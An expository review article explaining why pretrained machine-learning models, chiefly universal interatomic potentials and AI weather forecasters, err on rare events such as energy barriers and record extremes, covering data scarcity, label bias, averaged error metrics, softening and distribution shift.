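# Why pretrained models fail on rare events in specialised fields, and how far targeted fine-tuning corrects them

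## Pretrained models, fine-tuning and rare events

A pretrained model, or foundation model, is a machine-learning model trained on a large, broad dataset so that other people can reuse it for many tasks. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller dataset from the task at hand. The term "foundation model" comes from language processing. *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (2026) describes how large language models such as BERT learned from a lot of text and then did well at question answering and many other tasks. Chemists and weather forecasters have since adopted the approach, using models trained on millions of arrangements of atoms or some forty years of global weather.

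These models are accurate on average, but average accuracy is a poor guide to how well they predict rare events. Rare events, such as an atom jumping between sites in a crystal or a heatwave breaking the local record, occur so seldom that ordinary data collection yields few or no examples. A test set of ordinary cases contains almost none of them, so a model can get them badly wrong and still score well. This matters because rare events are often the reason for running the model. A battery designer needs to know how fast ions hop, and a city needs warning of record heat.

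### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Bommasani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, divide the making of such a model into pretraining and adaptation. Pretraining needs a loss, ℓ(x; θ), which measures how wrong the model is on a training example x when its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) have the values θ. An optimisation procedure changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over all n training examples:

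(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ; θ)

Each example counts once in the training loss, so if one example in a million shows a particular rare event, that event supplies one term in a million. Getting it right usually reduces the loss very little.

Zero-shot use means applying the pretrained model to a task with no further training. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and continues training on examples from the task. *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the main variants: a user can update all the parameters, freeze the early layers and update the rest, or freeze the whole model and train a few small added layers.

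Fine-tuning is attractive because it needs less labelled data. A label is the correct answer that the model should reproduce for a training example, and in science producing one may take hours of computing or require a laboratory measurement. According to *Fine-Tuning Unifies Foundational Machine-learned Interatomic Potential Architectures at ab initio Accuracy* (2025), fine-tuning a model of atoms typically takes orders of magnitude less data than training one from scratch to comparable accuracy.

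### Atoms and the energy surface

Much of the controlled evidence on rare events comes from simulations of atoms, because there a researcher can compute the correct answer for any case that seems interesting. The basic object is a configuration, one particular arrangement of atoms. Each configuration has an energy E(r, Z), which depends on the positions r of the atoms and on their atomic numbers Z, that is, on which elements they are. With the elements fixed, energy as a function of position forms the energy surface. It helps to picture a landscape. Stable structures sit at the bottoms of valleys, and the force on the atoms is the negative slope of the ground:

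F = −∇ᵣE(r, Z)

The minus sign means the force pushes downhill, and a steeper slope means a stronger push. A simulation computes the forces on every atom, moves each atom a very short distance in response, and repeats these two steps millions of times.

The standard source of energies and forces is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation. *BLIPs* (2025) notes that the computation DFT requires grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the system multiplies the work by eight. Even relaxing a structure to its nearest energy minimum may take tens to hundreds of force evaluations, according to *Worse Forces Can Lead to Better Structures* (2025). For decades the alternative was a hand-built formula with a few fitted constants, such as the Lennard-Jones potential for pairs of atoms. These formulas are fast, but they can only describe behaviour that their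 chosen form allows.

An interatomic potential is any model that predicts the energy of a configuration and the forces on its atoms, and the hand-built formulas are the oldest examples. A machine-learned potential replaces most of the fixed formula with a flexible function fitted to DFT results. Each training example is a configuration, and its label is the energy and forces that DFT assigns to it. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, give the usual loss for one example:

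L = λ_E (E_ref − Ê)² + λ_F Σᵢ ‖F_ref,i − F̂ᵢ‖²

Here "ref" marks the DFT values, the hats mark the model's predictions, the sum runs over the atoms, and the two λ's weight the energy and force terms. A universal potential is a pretrained potential that covers most chemical elements. MACE-MP-0, which many fine-tuning experiments use, was trained on data covering 89 elements, and the more recent Universal Model for Atoms (UMA) was trained on half a billion structures.

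Valleys tell a chemist which structures are stable. They do not tell how fast one structure turns into another. For a reaction to run, or for an atom to diffuse through a solid, the system has to climb out of one valley and drop into the next, and the easiest route goes over the lowest pass between them. The top of that pass is the transition state, and its height above the starting valley is the barrier, E_a. Atoms in the valley vibrate constantly, often around ten trillion times a second, and only a tiny share of those vibrations gathers enough energy to cross. To a good approximation the rate of crossing is

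k = ν exp(−E_a / k_BT)

where ν is the frequency of attempts, T the temperature and k_B Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Because the barrier stands inside an exponential, small errors in it become large errors in the rate. At room temperature, a barrier that is too low by 0.1 electronvolt makes the process run almost fifty times too fast. A potential can thus describe every stable structure well and still be useless for predicting how quickly a battery charges or a catalyst works.

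*Universal Interatomic Potentials as Configuration-Space Generators for One-Shot and Iterative Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that universal potentials used without fine-tuning do not reliably reproduce processes with high energy barriers. Its main example is the jump of a sulfur vacancy, a missing sulfur atom, through molybdenum disulfide. One known cause is softening, the tendency of universal potentials to underpredict energies and forces away from stable states.

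### Two ways to forecast the weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based forecast and an AI forecast side by side, so the two are easy to compare. The physics-based forecast starts from an analysis, which ECMWF's *Integrated Forecasting System* describes as the best possible estimate of the current state of the Earth system. The centre produces the analysis by combining the latest observations with a recent forecast. A computer then solves the equations of atmospheric motion forward in short time steps. Physics in Action's *How do we predict the weather?*, a lay account from Oxford, explains the principle with a moving ball. Calculating the ball's speed and position half a second ahead, then starting again from there, gives a prediction for the next hour after 7,200 repeats.

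Instead of solving these equations, an AI model learns how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, which requires a long record of past weather. Raw observations are too patchy for this, so developers use reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that fills the gaps between observations with a physics-based model. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) explains that the centre's current version, ERA5, goes back to 1940 at a resolution of about 30 kilometres, and that developers have trained most of today's AI weather models on it.

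In *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, for example, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) pretrained ECMWF's own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022. The model takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead, with the ERA5 data for that time as the label. For longer forecasts, each prediction becomes part of the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps. This takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor. *AIFS* (2024) estimates that a physics-based forecast needs on the order of a thousand ordinary processors.

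After pretraining, Moldovan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022, for about 7,900 training steps compared with 260,000 in pretraining. They wanted to adapt the model to the data it would receive in daily use and to make it forecast well from its own earlier output, up to 72 hours ahead. This was ordinary fine-tuning, with no special attention to extremes. Fine-tuning for rare events works the same way, but someone has to choose the training examples for that purpose.

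AI and physics-based forecasts are not fully independent, because the AI model learns from a reanalysis that a physics-based model helped to produce and starts from a physics-based analysis. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that the equations of motion apply in the same way beyond the historical record, but an AI model that learned from a few decades of past states might behave differently there.

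Researchers disagree about whether AI weather models can forecast record-breaking extremes. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that three AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and by more the further an event passed the old record. But those models each issued a single best forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested newer AI systems that forecast a range of possible outcomes, and these beat the physics-based equivalent on heat and cold records at almost every lead time. These results contradict the general claim that AI cannot forecast records.

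### What "out-of-distribution" means

Textbook machine learning assumes that training examples and later test cases come from the same probability distribution. Test cases that come from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) expresses this as a difference between P(X, Y) in training and P(X, Y) in use, where X stands for the inputs and Y for the correct answers.

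Often only the inputs change, while the rule that links them to the answers, P(Y | X), stays fixed. This is called covariate shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. In atomic simulation, the rule can change even though the laws of physics are the same for common and uncommon configurations, because different versions of DFT can assign different energies to the same configuration. A user whose new labels come from a different version than the pretraining labels has changed the rule as well as the inputs.

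The formal condition, taken literally, covers any difference between training and use. For rare events, separating three cases is more useful.

- **Rare but present.** The training data contain such inputs, but few of them. *Contextures* (2025) treats this as subpopulation shift: everything the model meets in use lies within the range of the training data, and only the proportions differ. A heatwave of a strength that occurred twice in the training years belongs here.
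- **Familiar in kind, greater in magnitude.** The training data contain weaker versions only. In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain in twelve hours on the area around Dubai, where the training data of the leading AI models held nothing above 33. Among atoms, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan give the example of two hydrogen atoms squeezed so close together that the forces between them far exceed the usual ones.
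- **New in kind.** The training data contain nothing similar, as when a potential that learned only from open chains of atoms has to deal with a ring.

The remedy depends on whether examples exist. A developer can give existing examples more weight, but if there are none, somebody has to produce them or the model has to extrapolate, extending a pattern beyond the data that established it.

It can be hard to tell which case applies, and published labels don't always help. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 tests by removing whole groups of materials from the training data, such as every compound of a given element, and then predicting the missing group's energies. On one large database, a graph neural network scored an R² above 0.95 (1 is perfect) for 85% of the elements removed, even though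 these seemed to be inputs of a new kind. Most of the test materials lay in regions of the models' internal representations that the training data covered well. The real failures, including compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, were mostly outside those regions, where more training data of the same sort helped little or even did harm.

Kreiman and Krishnapriyan use a different definition, counting a molecule as out-of-distribution if its forces, size or connectivity lie more than one standard deviation from the training average. If the values followed a bell curve, about a third of the training set would count as out-of-distribution on any one measure. They evaluated MACE-MP, a universal potential, on its own training data, and its errors still grew as forces moved away from typical values. Because these inputs were rare but present in the training data, the result is not evidence about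 extrapolation.

Similarly, a weather event can be unprecedented in one region but not elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, call an event out-of-distribution when at least one variable exceeds every value in the training data for that place. The Dubai storm meets this definition, but the training data held storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. They therefore call it a regional gray swan, and keep the term global gray swan for an event stronger than any similar one anywhere in the data. A model might forecast a regional gray swan by applying what it learned from other places, but it would have to extrapolate to forecast a global one.

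### Choosing which data to add

If a model fails because its training data lack certain events, the obvious remedy is to add some. The difficulty is knowing which. Covering everything in advance is hopeless even for simple systems: Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, cite one training set that needed 6,300 DFT calculations to capture eight crystal structures of pure aluminium. Active learning lets a rule choose instead. It is a loop of four steps:

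1. Generate candidates, for example by running a simulation with the current model and saving the configurations it passes through.
2. Score each candidate by how much the model would probably gain from its label.
3. Label the candidates that score highest, usually with DFT.
4. Update the model on the enlarged dataset, by retraining or by fine-tuning, and return to the first step.

The loop ends when it meets a criterion set by the user, such as a low enough score along the simulations that matter. It suits atoms better than weather because a chemist can run a DFT calculation for any configuration, while a forecaster who wants more examples of extreme weather has to search the archive or generate them with a physics-based model.

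The loop's success depends on the scoring step. The score is often an uncertainty estimate, which should indicate how far a prediction may be wrong. One common way to get it is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. The loop chooses useful data to label if the estimate is high where the errors are high, but if the estimate is low for a wrong prediction about a mountain pass, the loop may never run the one calculation that would correct it. Chepkasov and colleagues conclude from more than seventy studies that such estimates are frequently least reliable where they matter most. They also point out that choosing data actively and fine-tuning are separate decisions, since a user can fine-tune on a ready-made dataset without any scoring.

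This leaves three questions. Why do pretrained models fail on rare events, and how much of the failure comes from the data, the training method, or the way researchers measure errors? Does fine-tuning on a small number of chosen examples correct the failures, and what does the model lose in exchange? Is a model's own uncertainty a good guide to the data it needs, or would a simpler rule work as well?

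## Why rare events are scarce in training data

A rare event may be missing from a training set because it seldom happens, because the people who collected the data wanted something else, or because nobody could label it correctly. Often more than one of these reasons applies. The usual practice of averaging errors over all cases neither compensates for this scarcity in training nor reveals it in testing.

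### Nature seldom produces them

In a simulation of atoms, the temperature determines how often the system reaches high energies. Relative to the bottom of a valley on the energy surface, the probability of a state with extra energy E is

exp(−E / k_BT)

This is the Boltzmann factor, the same exponential that appears in the rate of barrier crossing. A plausible barrier for an atom hopping through a solid is 0.5 electronvolts above the minimum. At 300 K, about room temperature, k_BT is 0.0259 electronvolts, so the exponent for a state at that height is −19.3 and the factor is about 4 in a billion. A simulation that advances one femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) per step would need about 250 million steps on average to yield one snapshot of such a state, far too many if DFT has to compute the forces at every step.

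At 1,000 K the exponent is −5.8 and the factor is about 3 in a thousand, so heating makes the state more than 700,000 times as common. Heating is an obvious way to collect high-energy configurations, but it also introduces disorder that never occurs at room temperature, and the crystal may melt before the atom makes the hop of interest. Researchers can also bias a simulation by adding an artificial force that drives the system towards higher energy.

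Even the common states take many examples to cover. Chepkasov and colleagues cite a training protocol that needed 1,400 reference points to capture the four low-energy shapes of glycine, one of the smallest molecules in biology.

For weather, the limit is the length of the record. A once-in-100-years event has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year at a given place. If the years are independent and the climate is stable, the chance that 37 years of records contain no such event is

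0.99³⁷ ≈ 0.69

or about 69%. There is a 26% chance of exactly one example and only a 5% chance of two or more. A few more years hardly help: for the 44 years of reanalysis behind ECMWF's AIFS, the chance of no example is still 64%. Warming breaks the assumption of a stable climate, and for heat it makes the past record a poorer guide to what is coming.

However, this calculation applies to only one place. Across 1,000 independent places, the same 37 years would contain about 370 once-in-100-years events. Regional gray swans arise when the global data contain many such events but none from the city being forecast. Extreme weather also covers little of the map at any one time. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations.

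### Datasets built for other purposes

The early universal potentials were trained on data from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations on inorganic crystals. The database was built to determine which crystals are stable and what properties they have. The standard calculation for this is a relaxation, which starts from a guess at the crystal structure, computes the forces on the atoms, moves the atoms to lower the energy, and repeats until the forces almost vanish. Every step produces a configuration with an energy and a set of forces, so the intermediate steps can serve as training examples without further calculations. But a relaxation only moves towards a nearby energy minimum and does not cross the barriers between minima.

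Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *CHGNet*, turned these leftovers into a training set called MPtrj. From about 1.37 million relaxations and single-structure calculations, they kept 1.58 million configurations of roughly 146,000 compounds, about eleven per compound. They discarded near-duplicates. They also discarded any configuration with an energy more than 1 electronvolt per atom above that of the relaxed structure, because such a large difference could come from inconsistent calculation settings.

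Transition states are scarce in MPtrj because hardly anyone had computed them, not because that energy filter removed them. The configurations average about 31 atoms, so an atom halfway through a hop with a 0.5 electronvolt barrier raises the energy by only 0.016 electronvolts per atom, too little for the filter to exclude the configuration.

In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) attribute the softening of three early universal potentials to this concentration of data near energy minima. They note that the data also include only bulk crystals, without surfaces or defects, and call for datasets made for machine learning.

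In *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*, Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's OMat24, a dataset of 118 million labelled structures, most of them deliberately out of equilibrium. For one part of the dataset, they made 500 randomly distorted copies of each chosen crystal and used Boltzmann weights for 300, 500 or 1,000 K to select five. For another, they ran short DFT simulations at 1,000 and 3,000 K. At 3,000 K, the Boltzmann factor for a state 0.5 electronvolts higher in energy is about one-seventh.

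Even so, each of those simulations lasted only 50 steps of two femtoseconds. The total, 100 femtoseconds, is about the time of a single atomic vibration, so the atoms had little opportunity to cross an energy barrier. Barroso-Luque and colleagues acknowledge that OMat24 does not explicitly include transition states or breaking bonds, and leaves out point defects and surfaces, but they report that models trained on it predict the properties of defects and grain boundaries well. A training set can evidently help with an event it does not contain, as long as it includes similar distortions.

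Web data have gaps for a different reason. People write captions for other people and leave out what everyone can see or guess. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example that people are more likely to write "green banana" than "yellow banana". Models can handle missing colours because a colour looks much the same on any object. Relations in time are harder, since "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. Only about 0.2% of the data cover temporal reasoning, whereas the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, a widely used collection of web images and text.

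### Labels that are missing or wrong

Researchers cannot always produce the missing examples, because reference methods tend to have trouble with the same unusual cases. A DFT calculation repeatedly adjusts its description of the electrons until the answer stops changing, which may never happen for a badly distorted structure. Deng and colleagues removed calculations that had not converged from MPtrj. Barroso-Luque and colleagues started from relaxed crystals partly to avoid structures so strange that DFT would fail on them. These choices are sensible, but they leave less data on structures far from equilibrium.

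A calculation that converges can still give the wrong answer. OMat24 uses a standard version of DFT that often handles strongly interacting electrons badly, such as those in many transition-metal compounds. It also starts every calculation with the atoms' magnetic moments aligned, although in some materials the moments alternate in the lowest-energy arrangement. When Barroso-Luque and colleagues compared formation energies for 423 compounds with those from the Materials Project, the average difference was 13.5 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. Most differences above 50 thousandths involved magnetic compounds, and the largest were for compounds with different magnetic orders in the two databases. Their best model had an average error of 18 thousandths on a related measure of stability, so some apparent model error may be disagreement between labels.

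Some flaws in the labels matter less. Other researchers found that some OMat24 simulations contain a small net force on the whole crystal, which is physically impossible without an outside force. Models trained on those simulations still performed well when tested against more carefully converged calculations.

In weather, the reanalysis itself understates some extremes. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that ERA5 underestimates the maximum winds of tropical cyclones. One reason is that ERA5's grid is too coarse to capture the narrow ring of strongest winds around a cyclone's eye. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would forecast storms that are too weak, and a test against ERA5 would not detect the error. Adding more storms of the same kind would not fix this, because their labels would have the same bias.

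The bias may also outlast pretraining. Chalumeau and colleagues tested versions of two AI models, GenCast and FGN, trained first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational analyses, which contain stronger cyclone winds. The models' storm intensities stayed close to ERA5's. The researchers suggest that the pretraining data still influenced the models, although they had no model without ERA5 pretraining for comparison.

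### How averages hide the problem

Suppose that a model's typical error is e, and that on a small share p of cases its error is k times as large. The usual summary, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root:

RMSE² = (1 − p)e² + p(ke)² = e²[1 + p(k² − 1)]

If 0.1% of cases have ten times the usual error (p = 0.001, k = 10), the bracket equals 1.099. Its square root is 1.048, so the RMSE is only about 5% higher than if the rare cases were as accurate as the rest. The mean absolute error, which does not square the errors, is 0.9% higher.

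A 5% difference is easy to make up elsewhere. A model that eliminates the tenfold errors on rare cases would get practically the same benchmark score as one that keeps them but improves every ordinary prediction by 5%, though only the first would be useful to someone studying the rare cases. A small test set may not reveal the problem, because if one case in a thousand is rare, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

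The same arithmetic weakens the training signal from rare cases. With a squared-error loss, the rare cases in this example contribute about 9% of the total loss. But training changes the parameters according to the slope of the loss, which for a squared error grows in proportion to the error. If the predictions are otherwise equally sensitive to the parameters, each rare case, with an error ten times as large, has ten times the influence of an ordinary one. Because there are 999 ordinary cases for each rare one, the rare cases supply about 1% of the total influence on the parameters.

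Some training methods reduce this further. Deng and colleagues trained CHGNet with a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

L = ½(x − x̂)² if |x − x̂| < δ, otherwise δ(|x − x̂| − ½δ)

Above the threshold δ, set to 0.1 for CHGNet, a larger error has no more influence on training. CHGNet's average force error in testing was 0.077 electronvolts per ångström. An error ten times that size would have only 1.3 times the influence of an average one, and the rare cases' share of the total influence would fall from 1% without the cap to about 0.13%. The cap is useful because it keeps a few faulty labels from distorting the whole model, but it applies equally to large errors from real events that the model has not learned.

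Test sets often come from the same source as the training data, so they can miss failures on rare events. CHGNet's test set held 157,955 structures of compounds absent from the training set, which made it a fair test of the model on new materials. But those structures came from the same kinds of calculation as the training data, so the low test error revealed little about the model's accuracy on transition states.

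Global averages can obscure differences in how well AI weather models forecast cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues scored two such models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a forecast's whole range of outcomes with what happened. The models differed by about 1% over the globe, but around cyclones GenCast was 3 to 5% better for most of the forecast period. Yet at short and intermediate range, GenCast underestimated peak winds, the cyclones' most dangerous feature, by more than FourCastNet 3 did. The average score around cyclones did not show this error. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) similarly argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that current evaluation practices obscure language models' failures on rarely mentioned facts.

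### Whether accuracy follows frequency

A model should, in theory, do better on concepts it has seen more often. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on models that link images and text, because they can count how often a concept appears in the captions.

The best-known count is by Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test tasks and searched five pretraining datasets for examples in which both the image and the caption contained the concept. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which matches images to descriptions, and the others generated images. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

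performance ≈ a + b log₁₀(frequency)

Each further gain of b points required ten times as many examples. More than two-thirds of the concepts hardly appeared in the data. Datasets that differed greatly in size and curation had similar gaps, so combining several web collections would do little to fill them.

Models still scored higher on common concepts after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the test images, though overall performance fell. This suggests that near-copies of test images in the pretraining data are not the only cause of the trend, which also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images. On a test the researchers built from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake, CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The gap seemed to narrow as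 models got larger.

Later work has largely confirmed the trend, but suggests that the frequency of individual objects can predict performance even on combinations the model has never seen. This matters because no dataset could contain every combination. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on photographs whose objects never appeared together in pretraining. It did almost as well as on familiar combinations. The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted its success. Because that mean multiplies the frequencies, one very rare object lowers the predicted success for the whole combination.

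The results in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) are less encouraging. Qu and Xie generated images that paired an object with a likely or unlikely second object, and measured how much more often the two objects' names occurred together than chance would predict. CLIP named the object correctly 14 percentage points more often in the most usual pairings than in the most unusual ones, even after allowing for how common each word was. With the largest model they tried, the gap fell only from 14.8 points to 13.4. These results may be compatible with those of Wiedemer and colleagues, who used real photographs, in which the objects plausibly belong together, while many of Qu and Xie's pairs seldom or never do.

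Video retrieval is also sensitive to combinations, but frequency only loosely predicts individual results. Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, asked a model to find kitchen videos from descriptions such as "cut onion". It scored 24.3 out of 100 when pretraining had included the verb and noun together, and 14.9 when it had included them only separately. Among pairs seen together in pretraining, the frequencies of verb, noun and pair combined explained at most a fifth of the variation in scores. The linear trends in Udandarao and colleagues' plots look tighter partly because each point averages many concepts. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) also reports low accuracy on some common classes.

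Guo and Wray also found that better retrieval did not mean better understanding of the action. Models showed a stronger preference for the right noun on familiar pairs, but a slightly weaker one for the right verb. When Guo and Wray added the frequencies to an adapted model's scoring, so that it relied on familiarity, its average for matching videos to text rose from 32.9 to 33.7, but its score on unseen pairs fell from 26.1 to 24.5.

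Some evidence suggests that newer models and language models also do worse on what is rare in their training data. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL are worse at recognising emotions with rarer names, such as contempt, but it took the word frequencies from Google Books rather than the training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites studies in which larger language models still do much worse on rare facts than on common ones. In its own results, however, facts that occur exactly once in the training data are positively associated with scientific discovery.

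These studies do not provide a formula for atoms or weather, because an event such as a record heatwave is extreme as well as rare, while a photograph of eggnog is only rare.

Most of this evidence is also correlational, so rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) controlled the frequency. They invented two small tasks that ordinary text was unlikely to contain, a comparison and a form of addition. While pretraining language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, they inserted examples at rates from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Models learned the more frequent tasks first, and only the larger models learned the rare ones.

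Interference appears to explain why small models learn poorly from rare examples. Updates from common examples overwrite what a small model learned from one rare example before it sees the next. A larger model can fit the common examples well, after which they produce weaker updates and what it learns from rare examples can accumulate. Consistent with this, models learned less well when the same total number of rare examples was inserted in widely spaced bunches than when they were spread evenly.

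Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model on more examples of a target task may take fewer resources than enlarging the model. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* applied this idea to images by sampling rare concepts more often during pretraining. The resulting model beat a conventionally sampled one on rare concepts after training on half as many examples, and performed almost as well on common ones.

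## How models of atoms fail far from equilibrium

Softening tends to make the energy surface that a universal potential predicts too flat, with valleys too shallow and passes too low. In 2024, Deng and colleagues measured this error in several quantities that chemists routinely compute. Broader training data have since greatly reduced it, but current models still make large errors on energy barriers, and softening explains only some of them.

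### How softening arises

Near the bottom of a valley, the energy surface is close to a parabola. For an atom at a distance x from the minimum,

E = ½Kx² and F = −Kx

where K is the curvature, which measures how sharply the surface bends upwards. Suppose a model predicts a curvature of cK, with c below 1. Its energies and forces are then c times the correct ones. The atom's vibrational frequency is proportional to √K, so the predicted frequency is √c times the correct one. With c = 0.81, forces come out 19% too small and frequencies 10% too low.

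Relaxations contain little information about the curvature K. The force at an energy minimum is zero whatever K is, so only configurations displaced from the minimum provide information about it. MPtrj, the dataset used to train several of these models, contains few configurations far from a minimum.

Deng and colleagues attribute the bias towards low values to the small energies and forces that dominate the training data. A plausible statistical reason is that when a model cannot tell which of several answers is right, the prediction that minimises its average error lies near the middle of them. Force labels cluster around zero, so uncertain predictions tend to be too small, whereas sparse data alone might be expected to cause errors in both directions.

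These errors add up along a path. The height of a barrier equals the work needed to push the system from the valley to the pass, so a model that underestimates the opposing force at most points along the way also underestimates the barrier. Atoms in a simulation then cross it too often and diffuse too fast.

To measure the effect, Deng and colleagues plotted a model's predicted forces against the DFT forces for the same configurations and fitted a straight line:

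F_predicted ≈ s · F_DFT

The slope s is the softening scale. A value of 1 means that the model does not systematically overpredict or underpredict forces, though individual predictions may still be wrong. For high-energy configurations of the lithium compound Li₂B₃PO₈, CHGNet's slope was 0.859, so it predicted a force of 1 electronvolt per ångström as about 0.86 on average.

CHGNet's average force error for this compound was 0.190 electronvolts per ångström. Rescaling the forces to bring the slope to 1, which takes little more than one extra label, would reduce the error only to 0.162. The remaining 85% of the original error is scatter around the line.

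### Softening in the first universal potentials

Deng and colleagues tested three models trained on Materials Project relaxations: M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0.

| Property | Cases tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surface energy | 147 surfaces of 29 materials | Too low, with a few exceptions |
| Point-defect energy | 129 defects in 32 chemical systems | Mostly too low |
| Highest vibrational frequency | 229 compounds | Too low for over 90% |
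| Barrier to magnesium migration | 470 paths in 110 structures | Mostly too low; average error 0.30 eV (MACE-MP-0), 0.39 eV (CHGNet), 0.49 eV (M3GNet) |
| Forces in high-energy configurations | 1,000 compounds | Slope below 1 for over 90% |

Surfaces and defects are difficult for these models because some atoms there lack neighbours, which does not happen in perfect bulk crystals. The vibrational test, by contrast, involves only small displacements around an energy minimum, so the models' errors on it show that softening begins close to equilibrium, where the models do have training data.

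Softening can also distort predictions of which materials mix. Deng and colleagues computed the energy of mixing magnesium oxide with calcium oxide, two compounds that stay separate at low temperature. All three models correctly predicted that mixing requires energy, but underestimated how much. A phase diagram based on those energies would show the oxides dissolving in each other at too low a temperature.

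The broadest evidence comes from the 1,000 compounds, none of which were in the models' training data. Deng and colleagues simulated each compound at 1,000 K with CHGNet, picked ten configurations, stretched or compressed some of these by 3%, and recalculated the forces with DFT. The compounds cover a lot of chemistry, but the configurations are hot crystals, not transition states. The magnesium test is closer to rare events. Its method estimates the ion's path in advance and allows the surrounding atoms to adjust separately at each point, so its barriers are themselves approximate, usually to within about 0.02 electronvolts.

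MACE-MP-0 showed the least softening. It has about 11 times as many parameters as CHGNet and was trained on the same dataset, so size may help, but the two models also differ in design, and Deng and colleagues did not vary size on its own. They also found signs of softening in published results for GNoME, a Google DeepMind model. Training it on 89 million structures reduced the softening but did not eliminate it.

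### What a low barrier does to a rate

Take an ion that has to cross a barrier of 0.6 electronvolts and attempts to do so ten trillion times a second. At 300 K, k_BT is 0.02585 electronvolts, and the rate formula gives

k = 10¹³ × exp(−0.6 / 0.02585) ≈ 830 hops per second

If a model predicts a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts, the rate becomes

k = 10¹³ × exp(−0.3 / 0.02585) ≈ 91 million hops per second

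The predicted rate is too high by a factor of about 110,000. That factor depends only on the temperature and the 0.3 electronvolt error in the barrier, so it would be the same for any true barrier. If the predicted barrier were too low by 0.49 electronvolts, M3GNet's average error on the magnesium paths, the factor would be about 170 million.

Softening also lowers the attempt frequency, which slows the ion by only a few per cent. The error is much less serious at high temperatures. At 1,000 K, a barrier 0.3 electronvolts too low speeds up hopping by a factor of about 30, so a model that seems acceptable in a hot simulation may be useless at room temperature.

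DFT barriers are uncertain too. Their typical error is about 0.06 electronvolts, according to *Evaluation of Foundational Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials for Migration Barrier Predictions* (Bheemaguli, Xiao and Sai Gautam, 2025). An error of that size changes the calculated room-temperature diffusion rate by a factor of ten. The models' errors in Deng and colleagues' test were five to eight times as large. Deng and colleagues measured barriers but did not simulate diffusion, so these speed-ups are calculated from the formula.

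### Three kinds of shift

Unusually large forces are only one of the ways a configuration can differ from the training data. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan distinguish three kinds of shift:

- **Atomic features.** The system contains a different mix of elements or a different number of atoms, such as a 91-atom molecule for a model that learned mostly from small ones.
- **Force size.** The forces on the atoms are larger or smaller than usual.
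- **Connectivity.** The atoms have an unfamiliar pattern of neighbours. An example is P₄S₆, a tetrahedral molecule, for a model trained mostly on flat ones.

Connectivity matters because most modern potentials treat a structure as a graph. They link every pair of atoms closer than a fixed cutoff distance and pass information along the links. To compare two patterns of links, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan use the normalised graph Laplacian,

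L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where A records which atoms are linked, D records how many links each atom has, and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of L all lie between 0 and 2 and serve as a rough fingerprint of the pattern. The further a molecule's eigenvalues are from the training average, the more unusual its connectivity.

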